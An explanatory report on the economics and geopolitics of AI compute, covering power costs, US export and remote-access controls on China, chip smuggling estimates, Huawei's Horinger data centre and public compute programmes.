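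A GB300 uses about 2.1 kilowatts, so its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and about 31 cents at 15 cents. The 21-cent difference is only 6% to 9% of the basic cost of providing an hour on the chip, which is $2.40 to $3.60.

Slightly higher interest rates or legal uncertainty can cancel such a small advantage. Lokshin concludes that a lack of credibility holds poorer countries back more than a lack of cheap power. Foreign customers want enforceable data protection, stable regulation and a government on good terms with their own.

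### How the United States restricts China's access

Governments can override prices in deciding who gets compute first. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. But for four years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could usually rent it in a third country such as Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign compute that China could use remotely at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If 3 million H100e are in China itself, chips rented abroad provide about a quarter of the compute it can use in 2026.

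A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

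The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". One chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number:

- H100: 2,000 × 8 bits = 16,000
- 12 million ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is under 1% of the compute in one of China's larger data centres. Splitting the chips between sites doesn't necessarily get around the rule, because operators have to combine the totals for data centres that work together as one system, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. So the rule limits the everyday running of AI as well as the training of large models, though it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

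Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian firm therefore now needs US permission to get chips that an American cloud company can install in Malaysia without it.

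Smuggling is harder to stop. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Even if the entire $3.2 billion gap were B200s at $37,000 each, it would amount to only about 216,000 H100e. Epoch AI's range for all smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so most smuggled chips probably took other routes or never showed up in this trade data.

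### China's own chips

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, then calculated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them seemed to be running. In one image, the cooling fans' blades were blurred because they were turning.

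Cottier and Bye then assumed that those buildings were filled with chips that Huawei had sold about four months earlier, which gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Counting each 910C as 0.76 H100e, they estimate that the site has about 81,000 H100e (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Only two other Chinese sites that they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. It has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

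China has plenty of electricity, which partly makes up for its less efficient chips. The buildings now running at Huawei's Horinger site use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times the figure for Nvidia's GB200.

Power can't make up for a lack of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, and the gap may widen. Export controls keep Huawei from buying foreign high-bandwidth memory and the best manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

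- 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei would then produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would produce about 11% as much.

### The arguments over the controls

The US government's main argument is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that advanced AI could help China develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. A second argument is about timing. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, says that Anthropic and others believe AI may soon be able to build its own successors. They think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute, and that it can develop AI more slowly and carefully only if China has to slow down too.

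Opponents such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang answer that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, while sales would keep it dependent on American chips. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Huang's argument works only if American chips would replace Chinese ones. That is unlikely in the next few years, because memory and manufacturing limit Huawei's output more than demand does. American chips would mostly add to China's total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the sale of three million H200s in a year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this would roughly double the compute located in China. Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may have solved their memory problem, partly because they had no alternative.

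Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies:

| | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement against renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes the gap in 2030 more than three times as large if China's chip industry stays weak, but less than twice as large if the industry grows strongly. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and listens to competing advisers.

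### What the controls have done so far

China has far fewer chips than the United States, but its models are not far behind. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute and that its models are six to nine months ahead. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's sales have, it would take about two years to match the current American stock.

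This is partly because a developer can train a good model on a small share of a country's chips, and can learn from rivals' published work or model outputs. Serving that model to hundreds of millions of workers takes far more hardware. So a lack of chips probably limits how much work AI can do in China more than it limits the quality of the best Chinese model.

China lacks chips partly because of the controls and partly because its AI firms earn less. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Nobody knows how many chips the controls kept them from buying.

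It is too early to judge the November rule. Within weeks, owners in Southeast Asia were looking for new tenants for about 360,000 H100e, so Chinese companies lost access to some compute. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the new pressure, which includes a crackdown on training models on American models' outputs, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, the top of the range Wang already gives.

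The rule covers compute supplied to or for Chinese companies. A Brazilian bank can presumably still download a Chinese model and run it on rented American chips, so the rule won't stop Chinese models from spreading the way Bresnick describes.

### Public compute

Other governments are trying to get more chips for their own researchers and companies. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If they use chips like the B200, each would have 250,000 H100e, three times as much as Horinger. Four or five of them would match Colossus 2's current capacity.

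Poorer countries can't build on that scale. The World Bank suggests subsidising compute for researchers and small businesses, sharing data centres with neighbouring countries, or building with private partners. India already subsidises chip rental for researchers and startups through its IndiaAI Mission.

A small country will usually get more compute for its money by helping people rent it abroad than by building data centres at home. A data centre needs reliable power and many local customers, and chips that sit idle half the time cost twice as much per hour of use. Lokshin estimates that even the best location reduces the cost by at most a fifth.

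A domestic data centre offers some protection if a foreign government or company cuts off access. But a country still has to import the chips, and since November 2026 Brazil and Indonesia have needed American licences for theirs.
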